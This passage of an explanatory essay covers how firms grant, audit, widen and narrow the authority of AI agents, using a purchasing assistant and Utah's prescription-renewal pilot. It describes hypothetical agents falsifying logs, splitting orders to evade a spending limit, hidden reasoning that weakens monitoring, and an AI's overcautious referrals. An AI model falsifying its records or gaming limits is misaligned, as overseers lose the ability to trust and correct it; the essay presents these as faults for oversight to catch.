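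For one email, all three logs match. For another, the agent logged that the user had clicked a confirmation in its chat window, but the authorisation server recorded no such approval. If the server's log is complete, sending that email broke the policy and the firm's statement is false. For a third, the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. It is unclear whether the user approved that email, so the verdict is "undecidable".

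A single breach disproves the firm's statement, but confirming the statement takes evidence about every email in the period. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a fault in its own right. Otherwise a firm that loses its logs could look better than one that keeps them, because missing logs can't reveal a breach.

### What a usable record holds

For one of the purchasing assistant's orders, a usable record has six entries:

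| Entry | Example | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant and version | Office supplies, version 3, in force since March 1 | Authorisation server |
| Chain of delegation | Head of procurement, then the assistant | Authorisation server |
| Act with its arguments | Pay $480 to an approved supplier, at the account on file, for four lamps | The assistant |
| Rule applied | Clause 2, orders below $500; $3,120 of the month's $5,000 already spent | The program that checks the assistant's requests |
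| Human approval | None required | Authorisation server |
| Effect | Card charged at 10:04; lamps delivered on March 14 | Card issuer and warehouse |

An audit log can easily leave out an action's arguments. Zhao points to a September 2026 draft from an IETF working group that sets seven minimum fields for an agent's audit log. The fields include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so a log that met this minimum could show that the assistant had made a payment without showing whom it had paid.

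*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes one record for each decision, containing the whole chain of delegation and the clauses that produced the decision. If a supplier disputes a refusal, the firm can find the clause responsible and correct it.

Timestamps can also mislead if the clocks that produce them disagree. In Zhao's example, the user approved one email at 10:02:11 and the gateway delivered it at 10:02:15. If the gateway's clock had been five seconds slow, it would have recorded the delivery at 10:02:10, one second before the approval.

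*Overlaying Governance*, published in June 2026, makes audit one of its requirements for authorising agents. Because agents find and call one another as they work, nobody can prevent all misuse, so the system must provide a faithful record of events that affect authority, both while agents are running and afterwards. The framework is built around one question: why may this agent do this to this resource on behalf of this user? The answer has three parts:

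- The user has the permission.
- An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from the user to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the resource belongs to.

The paper proves that no agent can get access without all three if the firm's permissions meet certain conditions. The checks are also fast, taking a median of less than 7 milliseconds even in a test with about 786,000 recorded relationships.

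These tests measured speed and memory, not whether an auditor could reconstruct an old decision. The framework's answers come from a live map of delegations, which changes whenever one begins or ends. The firm can find out in June who could open a folder in March only if it recorded each change and when it happened. The three-part answer also explains only why the assistant could open the folder. Someone still has to judge whether the furniture job gave it a reason to.

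When a chain runs through several companies, someone has to keep their records consistent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns this job to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents.

### A record the agent doesn't write

Software can protect a log by adding to each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that a later edit breaks the chain. But this protects only the entries that are in the log. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log that an agent's own software kept. The chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. If an agent's software leaves out an act, the other entries look the same as if the act had never happened, so no test of those entries can reveal the omission.

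The purchasing firm already has a second record in its card statement, and staff should compare it with the assistant's log in both directions. A charge with no log entry may mean that the assistant, or someone else with its card details, made a purchase that the log doesn't capture. A log entry with no charge may be a declined payment or an order that never went through. Suppliers who invoice monthly don't appear on the statement, so staff also need to check their invoices against the log.

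Having a second AI agent check the assistant's log is no substitute, because it would miss the same omissions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that nobody call a result "verified" without stating who checked it, what evidence they used and how independent they were of the agent.

### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act will require logging for some agents. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Most of the Act's rules have applied since August 2, 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems start later. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October, they apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

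A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. At the end of September, the European logging standard was still awaiting approval, and by October one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly give the EU more time. If so, firms can expect much the same logging duty later.

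An assistant that orders paper is unlikely to count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants for the same firm probably would. Even for high-risk systems, as Zhao notes, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A firm could comply with it and still be unable to show that an agent acted within the authority it was granted.

### How many acts to check

A program can compare every order with a price cap or a supplier list, so the firm doesn't need to sample for those limits. Sampling is for questions that take a person's time, such as whether an order served its task. If a share p of acts breach the grant, the chance that n random checks include at least one breach is

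chance of finding a breach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of acts breach the grant, 300 checks find at least one with 95 percent probability. The same number does much worse when the breaches are concentrated in a small class. Suppose payments to new suppliers make up 1 percent of the assistant's acts, and 10 percent of those payments breach the grant. Breaches in that class are then only 0.1 percent of all acts:

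| Where the auditor samples | Share in breach | Checks | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All acts | 1% | 300 | 95% |
| All acts | 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| All acts | 0.1% | 2,995 | 95% |
| Payments to new suppliers | 10% | 29 | 95% |

On average, 300 random checks include only three payments to new suppliers. Sampling only from those payments takes about a hundredth of the work for the same chance of success.

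The formula assumes a large number of acts to draw from. If the assistant performs 4,000 acts a month, only 40 are payments to new suppliers, and 21 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the four breaches. Checking all 40 would be simpler.

The formula also holds only if the reviewer recognises every breach. If the reviewer notices only 70 percent of them, 300 checks at a 1 percent breach rate have an 88 percent chance of catching at least one, and raising that chance to 95 percent takes 427 checks. Even if 300 checks find no breaches, the true rate could still be close to 1 percent, or about 40 breaches a month.

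As with the purchase-card audits, a sample from one class can't show how common breaches are outside that class, so the firm should take both samples. It should draw them from the card statement and the suppliers' invoices, because a sample of the assistant's log would miss any order the assistant never logged.

### Inspections and complaints

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of what agencies do. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let outsiders report problems, and responds when they do. They argued that Congress prefers fire alarms, which take less of its time and effort, and that it can rely on them without neglecting its duty. In practice, Congress also conducts much oversight that no complaint prompted.

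Complaints can alert the purchasing firm to a breach when it hurts someone who will notice. A supplier the assistant forgot to pay will soon call, but one it paid twice may keep quiet. A branch manager whose desks arrive on time has no reason to ask whether the dealer was on the approved list. If ten of the month's 40 breaches harm somebody and half of those people complain, the firm hears of five and can't work out from them that there were 40.

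Inspection is the only practical way to estimate how often the assistant breaches its grant, and to find breaches that benefit everyone who knows about them. Complaints are better at revealing faults that nobody thought to look for. They can also guide inspections, as when three complaints about late refunds justify inspecting a sample of refunds.

People can complain only if they know that an agent acted and who is responsible for it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes that an affected person should see the action that involved them, the basis claimed for it, the responsible provider and the available remedy, but nothing about anyone else. For orders the assistant places, this could be a line on the order citing the grant and giving a contact in procurement.

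### Stated reasons as evidence

An auditor who finds an odd order can ask the assistant why it placed the order, or read the reasoning it wrote as it worked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that developers log such reasoning, including rejected plans. These explanations can give the auditor a lead, perhaps by mentioning a web page that misled the assistant. But they are a poor basis for a verdict, because they come from the assistant itself and may leave out what led to the order.

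This problem is likely to get worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that make written reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing the steps down, and controlling what the reasoning contains. Better base models are better at the first, and reinforcement learning can increase the second. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its tests of models before release, also finds that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

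The institute's warning covers agents' actions as well as their written reasoning, because monitors review both and actions can also be hard to interpret. But the card issuer's record of a $480 payment and the authorisation server's record of the grant don't depend on the assistant's account. An audit should rest on such records and use the agent's explanation to decide where to look next. If the assistant reports that it changed suppliers because the usual one was out of stock, the auditor should look for the catalogue page it retrieved. If nobody saved the page, the explanation remains unproved.

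Similarly, a record of human approval can show that a buyer approved a payee and an amount, but not that the buyer understood the request. The buyer may not even have read it, since people readily click through prompts.

### The cost and privacy of full logging

Logging everything is expensive and risky, even though storage is cheap. According to Surapani and colleagues, the links showing which information led to which act are the most expensive part of a log to record and search at scale. They also warn that a complete log may contain the full task, the agent's reasoning, personal data and the contents of access tokens, which makes it a valuable target for thieves.

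The mail gateway in Zhao's example stores less by recording a fingerprint of each attachment instead of a copy. The auditor can still confirm that the agent sent the file the user approved. But fingerprints protect short values such as phone numbers poorly, because anyone can compute the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends redaction, retention limits or summaries for sensitive records. Redaction can easily remove details that an audit needs. For example, if the firm blanks out the payee, nobody can later tell whether the payee was on the approved list. The firm should therefore first decide how it will test each grant, then keep the details that the test uses.

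For the purchasing assistant, these are roughly the six entries in the table, which the firm could keep as long as it keeps its invoices. It could delete prompts, web pages and written reasoning after the next quarterly audit, except for orders in dispute or under investigation. Deleting them much sooner would be risky because complaints and bills arrive late. The haulage company took a month to send its invoice, and a firm that had deleted everything after two weeks would have to rely on the company's account of the booking.

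## Widening and narrowing a grant as evidence comes in

Suppose an audit of 250 of the purchasing assistant's office supply orders finds nothing wrong. The head of procurement now has a reason to let the assistant spend more on office supplies. It is less clear whether the same orders justify letting it buy software, or whether they will still count as evidence after the vendor replaces the model next week.

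### What a track record belongs to

If the firm credits the record to the assistant as a whole, success in ordering paper would count towards buying software licences, which calls for different judgement. If it credits the record to the action class instead, any other agent that places small orders would get credit for orders it didn't place. The most careful choice is to credit the record only to the version that produced it, for that class of action and under similar conditions, but each combination of version, class and conditions then starts with few cases or none. California makes a similar trade-off in its permits by requiring new test miles before a manufacturer can extend its vehicles' domain.

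### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start or change a treatment, or handle controlled substances.

Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system handles that class alone. The signed contract sets a weaker rule. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, the count is of patients, with all drugs taken together:

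1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same numbers for the first two phases. Doctronic may follow the stricter rule voluntarily, but the contract doesn't require it. The contract also lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

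On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the system must show consistent safety in each phase before the next begins, and the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its benchmarks.

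ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the pilot as still in its first phase. The contract runs for 12 months from signing, so the pilot needs an extension to continue past October 2026.

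The state has published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31 percent of the referrals overcautious.

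Fierce Healthcare also reports that in 97 percent of cases at least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate. This figure provides limited reassurance because a second doctor reviewed a case only if the first had objected, which could raise the approval rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked with Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

When people supervise an AI system, its safety record partly reflects their work. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents about three months in. That is evidence about the system and a doctor together, because a doctor could stop any bad prescription renewal. The rate at which doctors agreed with the system's recommendations is better evidence about the system alone, since it measures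 the recommendations before doctors correct them.

Doctronic's application relied on a study of a different kind of work, 500 urgent-care consultations in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that urgent care and chronic care carry different risks. Whether a long-standing dose is still right often depends on changes in kidney function or blood pressure that one online conversation may not reveal.

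### What 250 clean cases show

Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. As with audit samples, the chance that n cases in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the system's failure rate. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the record can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If reviewers find no failures in 250 cases, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.2 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but a rate of 1.2 percent would mean 1,200 failures a year across 100,000 renewals. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble past ones and that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 70 percent, the limit rises to about 1.7 percent.

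Pooling several classes gives a tighter limit, but only on their average:

| Clean record | Cases | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| One class | 250 | 1.2% |
| Ten classes pooled, 250 cases each | 2,500 | 0.12% |
| One of Utah's nine classes, with 250 cases divided equally | 28 | 10% |
| Utah's five blood-thinning drugs, with 250 cases spread evenly over 192 drugs | 7 | 35% |

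Across ten classes of equal size, an average failure rate of 0.12 percent could mean that nine never fail and the tenth fails 1.2 percent of the time. Averages can also hide failures that have already happened. If one class has five failures in 250 cases and the other nine have none, its failure rate is 2 percent, but the pooled rate is only 0.2 percent.

The last two rows are only illustrations, because common drugs will have more cases than rare ones. They still show how much weaker the contract's rule is than the one reported in the press. After 250 patients, the state could know a lot about the average renewal but very little about renewals of blood thinners, where a mistake can cause a serious bleed.

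Testing each class separately also has problems. If ten classes all fail 1.2 percent of the time, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one gets through 250 cases without a failure. A good class that fails only 0.5 percent of the time has a 29 percent chance of doing the same. A principal can allow one failure without weakening the limit if it tests about 400 cases and chooses that rule before counting.

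### Entrusting one activity at a time

Medical training keeps such records separate for each activity. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed that supervisors decide activity by activity what to entrust to a trainee. A trainee might admit routine patients alone while still needing a supervisor in the room for a difficult procedure. Training programmes commonly use five steps, in which the trainee first watches, then acts with a supervisor present, then with one on call, then alone, and finally supervises others.

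Utah's three phases are similar steps, but the contract moves all 192 drugs through them together. The state's May memorandum began to treat some of the drugs differently. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Before renewing any of three blood thinners, the system would have to ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and pass the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients on these blood thinners would also need a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would need a visit at day 60 and then every quarter.

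These proposals followed concerns about particular drugs from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, not failures in the pilot. Such concerns are a sound reason to narrow a grant when a failure could be severe and the class has too few cases to show whether failures are rare. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that one drug has come off the list. They also suggest a state-monitored "digital residency" for medical AI.

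A supervisor can often guess from a trainee's work on one activity how they will handle a related one. An AI system's abilities may be much less even than a trainee's, which strengthens the case for keeping a separate record for each activity.

### Earned authority under a fixed ceiling

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a way to let an agent earn authority without letting it earn too much. The principal sets three things when it gives the grant: a ceiling on the effects the agent may ever have, a smaller set of permissions that are active at first, and a list of the changes to the agent or its work that the grant can survive. At any later time,

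active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

Anyone can freely narrow the active authority, but widening it requires the kind of evidence the grant specifies. Only the principal can raise the ceiling, by issuing a new grant. The purchasing firm might set a ceiling of $2,000 per order, start the assistant at $500, and raise its limit to $1,000 after a good record. Orders above $2,000 would require a new grant, however good the record.

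If the agent changes in a way that isn't on the list of permitted changes, the grant is suspended before the next protected act, even if that act would be well below the ceiling. A change in the agent's task can trigger this even if its software stays the same. For example, a coding agent that moves from testing a program to publishing it has the same model and tools, but its mistakes now affect other people.

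Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can push its effects above the ceiling, as long as every protected act goes through a monitor that the agent can't alter and that never underestimates an act's effects. Sub-agents must stay under the ceiling too. The proof doesn't show that acts below the ceiling are wise.

The fixed ceiling matters because an agent can influence its own record. An assistant that chooses what to buy could build a record of 250 clean orders by buying only printer paper. Success at ordinary work is also weak evidence of resistance to attack. In Utah, outside testers found potential weaknesses under hostile use during the same months that nobody reported a serious incident. Zhang and Zhang therefore treat test results and work history as grounds for widening a grant below the ceiling. Any stronger security guarantee needs evidence that the agent can't produce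 itself, such as an independent evaluation or a person's fresh signature.

The proposal is a formal model, with no measurements of how often it would suspend a sound agent. The proof also offers very little protection if the firm sets a high ceiling, such as $50,000, to avoid ever having to revisit it.

### When an update should reset the record

Resetting the record after every change would be safe but often impractical. If a class gets 100 orders a month and the vendor updates the software monthly, no version will ever reach 250. Ignoring updates is worse, because the new version then exercises authority that the old one earned. A reset should cover the acts that the change could affect:

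| Change | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Reset every class |
| Staff rewrite the instructions for one class | Reset that class |
| The assistant gets a new tool | Reset the classes in which it can use the tool |
| The assistant saves a note that will guide later orders | Review the note, and reset the classes it affects |
| The assistant moves from drafting orders to paying | Keep the drafting record and start one for payments |
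| Someone weakens the checks or the log | Suspend the grant until the checks are restored |
| The vendor fixes a display fault | Keep the record if a replay of old orders gives the same decisions |

A replay can also shorten the wait after a reset. The firm gives the new version 250 old requests, blocks it from placing orders, and has staff review its decisions. This works only if the vendor hasn't used those requests to train the new version, and it can't show how suppliers would respond to different orders, so the firm should still review some live orders before restoring the old limit. Because a dozen small updates can add up to a different agent, the firm should also compare each new version with the one that produced the record.

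Under Utah's contract, the system is expected to get regular updates and to be trained on feedback from clinical outcomes, but the contract has no reset clause. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been overcautious. The overcautious cases are about 9 percent of all requests (31 percent of 28 percent). The earlier agreement rate doesn't cover them, because the old version never recommended renewing them. If the tuned system approved that many more requests and one in five of the new approvals was wrong, those errors would be only about 2 percent of all its approvals. Doctors would need to review the new approvals separately to notice the problem. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor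 may change a tool already in use without the scrutiny it first received.

### What usage data can and can't show

People also extend an agent's autonomy informally, as they get used to it. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, sessions without approval prompts gradually became more common over a user's first 750 or so sessions. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, the longest runs (at the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so new models alone probably don't explain it.

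Growing trust is one explanation for the rise. The study's text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives another. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise may come from users adjusting that setting to their preferences as they learn what Claude can do. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the product long before their 750th session. A later usage study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but a large sample doesn't remove this kind of bias.

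These figures measure how much freedom people give an agent, not how often it fails. A user who turns off the prompts will see fewer of its mistakes. Even the rise in interruptions among experienced users is ambiguous, since a user may interrupt to stop an error or to add an idea. To measure safety, someone has to check a sample of the agent's actions against a standard, whether or not the user noticed a problem.

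Anthropic also describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic cited a METR estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate. Later models can do more, but a 50 percent success rate measures ability and is a poor basis for letting an agent make payments unsupervised. Turning off approval prompts for a whole session also widens the grant for every class of action at once, including those in which the agent has no track record.

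### Triggers for narrowing and restoring

A grant should specify in advance what will narrow it, because staff who rely on an agent will be tempted to explain each failure away. For the purchasing assistant, the triggers might be:

| Trigger | Response | Evidence needed to restore the grant |
|---|---|---|
| One serious loss that the firm can't undo | Require approval for that class | A known cause, a fix, and clean tests on similar cases |
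| Two or more failures in a reviewed batch of 100 | Require approval for that class | 250 clean orders under review |
| A new version or new conditions | Return the affected classes to review | A replay, followed by some live orders |
| False reports or unexplained gaps in the log | Suspend the assistant | Agreement between its records and outside ones |

If a class fails 5 percent of the time, the second trigger would catch it in 96 percent of batches. The trigger would also wrongly narrow a class in 9 percent of batches if that class fails only 0.5 percent of the time. This trade-off is reasonable if narrowing only means that a buyer approves each order for a while. If narrowing would stop urgent work, the firm could review a second batch first.

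The third trigger, which doesn't require any failure, is that the evidence for a grant gets worse or no longer applies. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that authority should contract when this happens and may recover, up to the limit set by the principal, when there is good evidence again. If a firm narrows grants readily but has no way to restore them, its agent will end up having to ask about everything, and its buyers will approve the requests without reading them.

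Restoring a grant should take more evidence than narrowing it, and the evidence should come from the conditions that caused the problem. Waymo returned to freeways after a software update, but its cars entered closed lanes again in November. Even many miles on clear freeways would have been weak evidence that the update worked. If the assistant has overpaid in a foreign currency, the firm should test it on foreign invoices. The firm can then restore the grant in steps like Utah's, with a buyer reviewing each foreign order before payment, then each one after payment, and finally only a sample.

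## Choosing the unit, with a worked case

A firm has to write the first version of a grant before it has any evidence, though it can adjust the grant as evidence comes in. Most firms will need more than one unit, because a purchasing agent's work includes harmless searches, small orders and a few acts that could lose a lot of money. The procedure below sets an outer limit on the agent and then uses narrower units inside it.

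### The procedure

1. **List the acts.** Describe each act by its effect, such as sending money to a new account, because tools change while the effects remain what the firm cares about. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, also recommend comparing different plans for the work before trimming the permissions for any one of them. An assistant that collects prices from catalogues, for example, needs no permission to send dealers the firm's budget.
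2. **Rate each act for reversibility, cost of checking and frequency.** Include what the act sets off. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, warns that a change to data may be hard to reverse once it has triggered an obligation such as a sale.
3. **Set a ceiling for the holder.** This limits the damage if a later step contains a mistake. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes one way to do it, in which an agent may do only what its user's permissions, its own role and the current context all allow. The agent can then never do more than the person it works for.
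4. **Add operating conditions** that a separate program can check.
5. **Fix rules for the dangerous classes of action.** These apply to every task. Otherwise each person who writes a task grant has to remember the danger, and sooner or later someone will forget.
6. **Issue task grants inside those rules.** Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in IMDA's case studies, does this for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin.
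7. **Use an outcome grant only where the result is cheap to check and the means are bounded.** Finding the lowest price for a listed product qualifies if the agent can only search approved catalogues. Keeping suppliers happy does not.

### An invented case

Suppose the purchasing firm has grown and now runs twenty copies of its assistant. Together they perform 2,000 acts a day across 400 tasks. The firm has also lifted its ban on the assistant changing suppliers' bank details, to save time. All the figures are invented.

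| Act | Number a day | Can the firm undo it? | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search catalogues | 1,000 | Nothing to undo | Rarely necessary |
| Write to suppliers | 240 | No | A person reads a sample |
| Order supplies below $500 | 400 | Usually, by returning them | Software compares the price and supplier |
| Place a larger order | 40 | Sometimes, for a fee | A buyer reads the request |
| Pay an invoice | 300 | Seldom | Software matches it to the order and delivery |
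| Change a supplier's bank details | 20 | Only until a payment goes out | A clerk phones the supplier |

The bank changes are dangerous but rare enough to check. If each check took six minutes, checking all 2,000 acts would take 200 hours a day, while checking the twenty bank changes would take two hours.

The vendor then updates the model, and two of the twenty bank changes each day are wrong. Each wrong change costs the firm $4,000, so it loses $8,000 a day. Stopping all twenty copies would halt 2,000 acts a day. The bank changes occur in 15 tasks that average five acts each, so cancelling those tasks would halt about 75 acts. Closing the class of bank changes would halt only those 20 acts.

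The actual difference between the last two is smaller, because some of the other acts in those 15 tasks can't go ahead until the bank details are right. But cancelling today's tasks doesn't stop the 15 that will arrive tomorrow, whereas the class stays closed until someone reopens it. Stopping a single copy would achieve little, since all twenty run the same faulty version.

The firm's loss also depends on when it checks. Suppose it delegates an outcome to the assistant, paying suppliers on time, and reviews the result after 20 working days. Its accounts show the misdirected payments as paid, so the firm doesn't notice the fault earlier, and by then it has lost $160,000. If a clerk checks every bank change at the end of each day, the firm finds the fault on the first day and loses about $8,000. A clerk who notices only 70 percent of errors has a 9 percent chance of missing both of a day's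 errors, which raises the expected loss to about $8,800. Checking a random 100 of the day's acts would be much worse, because the sample would have only about a 10 percent chance of including either error.

The same twenty phone calls are more useful if the clerk makes them before any payment goes to the new account. The firm can still undo the change then, so it loses money only if the clerk confirms a wrong change.

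### Two different faults

Now suppose the assistant also falsifies its records. It logs that it emailed suppliers to confirm their new details, but the mail gateway shows no such messages. No longer letting the assistant make bank changes would still stop the known losses, but the firm can no longer trust its account of its other 1,980 acts.

If a day's delay costs the firm $2 for each sound act, stopping those acts as well costs $3,960 a day. A single hidden error costing $4,000 a day would outweigh that. The firm should therefore stop all twenty copies unless it has good reason to think the errors hidden by the false records cost less than the delay.

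The business can restart sooner if it has records that the assistant didn't write. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, recommends denying agents write access to logs and using independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. If the payment service and the warehouse keep their own records, staff can check small orders against them and release that class first.

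In the third version, the records are accurate and the bank changes are correct, but the assistant splits orders to stay under the $500 limit. It turns an $1,800 request for chairs into four orders of $450, and different copies of the assistant place them. A rule for small orders allows all four, and closing the small-order class would halt 400 orders a day. If the splits occur in ten tasks a day, cancelling those tasks would halt about 50 acts.

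The lasting fix is to apply the limit to the task, through a budget that all the copies share. The assistant should reserve the full $1,800 at the start, which would send the request to a buyer. If the software only added up orders as they arrived, it would allow the first and refuse the second, leaving the office with a quarter of its chairs.

### The four units compared

The collateral stoppage figures are for the original fault in the bank changes.

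| Unit | Time to take effect | Completeness | Collateral stoppage | Attribution | Was the act permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Short, with one switch for all copies | Misses queued work and orders that suppliers accept in the agent's name | 100% | Clear if each copy has its own identifier | Easy to answer, but the grant permits too much |
| Task | Longer if many tasks have the fault | Good if everything has the task's identifier, but new tasks can repeat the fault | 3.7% | Clear if the identifier survives each handover | Someone must judge what the task needed |
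| Action class | Short, if there is one checkpoint | Misses other routes to the same effect | 0.9% | Needs a separate record of who acted | Clear if a program can check the terms |
| Outcome | Long, because nobody listed the acts | Poor, because contracts and scripts may remain | Up to 100%, if all the work serves that outcome | Clearer if the outcome has its own account | Clear only for the explicit limits |

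The action class does so well on collateral stoppage because this fault is confined to one class. If the update had made the assistant misread delivery addresses, the fault would affect orders of every size and the firm would have to close several classes.

### The finished grant

After these three faults, the firm might write the following grant.

1. The head of procurement gives this grant and answers for what the assistant does under it. It runs from January 4 to March 31.
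2. The holders are the twenty listed copies of the purchasing assistant, each with its own account and the listed model, instructions and tools. If any of these change, the assistant may only search and draft until the head of procurement renews the grant.
3. The assistant may search approved suppliers' catalogues, write to those suppliers, order listed products from them, and pay their invoices. It may do nothing else, except as clause 6 allows.
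4. No order may exceed $5,000. All copies together may order no more than $100,000 worth of goods a day. The assistant may pay an invoice only if it is below $10,000 and matches an order and a delivery note.
5. The assistant may place an order below $500 without asking. A buyer must approve any larger order. All orders for one request count as one order, whichever copies place them.
6. The assistant may enter a change to a supplier's bank details. Nobody may pay the new account until a clerk has phoned the supplier, using the number already on file, and confirmed the change.
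7. Every order must belong to a numbered request from an employee. Permission to order ends when the goods arrive, or after 30 days if that is sooner.
8. To find the lowest price for a listed product, the assistant may search approved catalogues in any way it likes.
9. The assistant may ask a sub-agent to search, but not to order, pay or delegate further.
10. The authorisation server, payment service and mail gateway keep the records. The assistant cannot edit them.
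11. The accounts manager may close bank changes or payments. The head of procurement may cancel any request or close any class. Either of them, or the IT manager on duty, may stop all copies, and must do so if the assistant has falsified a record.
12. If nobody renews this grant by March 31, a person must approve every order, payment and message to a supplier.

Clause 6 keeps each bank change reversible until someone has checked it, so an outright ban on these changes is unnecessary. Clause 12 lets work continue after the grant expires, but slowly enough that someone will want to renew the grant.

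Software that sits between the assistant and the firm's money has to enforce clauses 4 to 6.

### Signs of a badly chosen unit

Some problems become visible only once the grant is in use. The firm should reconsider the unit if it notices any of these:

- Staff put off revoking a grant because too much other work would stop. The unit is too broad.
- A fault returns in new tasks after staff have cancelled the old ones. It probably belongs to an action class or to the model version.
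- Every order is within its limit, but the total is over budget. The limit should cover the task or the whole group of agents.
- The agent uses only a small part of what it may do. Wei and Xiong propose measuring this as the share of granted effects that the agent actually uses. A low share is a reason to look for permissions to remove, although a rarely used emergency permission may be worth keeping.
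- Reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, since low figures may mean that they have stopped reading. The requests may also be so harmless that the class needs no approval.
- The same request for extra permission arrives every week. The task grant leaves out something that the work routinely needs.
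- An auditor can tell which copy placed an order, but has to ask the head of procurement whether the grant allowed it. The grant probably attaches to the agent or an outcome where it should name a class.

### Published guidance

Official guidance covers most of the steps in this procedure but pays less attention to which unit should carry a permission. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a framework announced in January, which IMDA updated in May and June. The framework recommends limiting an agent's tools, its autonomy and what it can affect. Under the framework, permissions should be narrow, last for a set time or session, and not exceed those of the person who grants them, and people should approve irreversible or high-stakes actions.

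The framework therefore uses different units for different purposes. Each agent has its own identity, its permissions may depend on its role or task, and approval depends on the action. A firm that follows this advice will have several parts of a good grant, but must still decide how to combine them.

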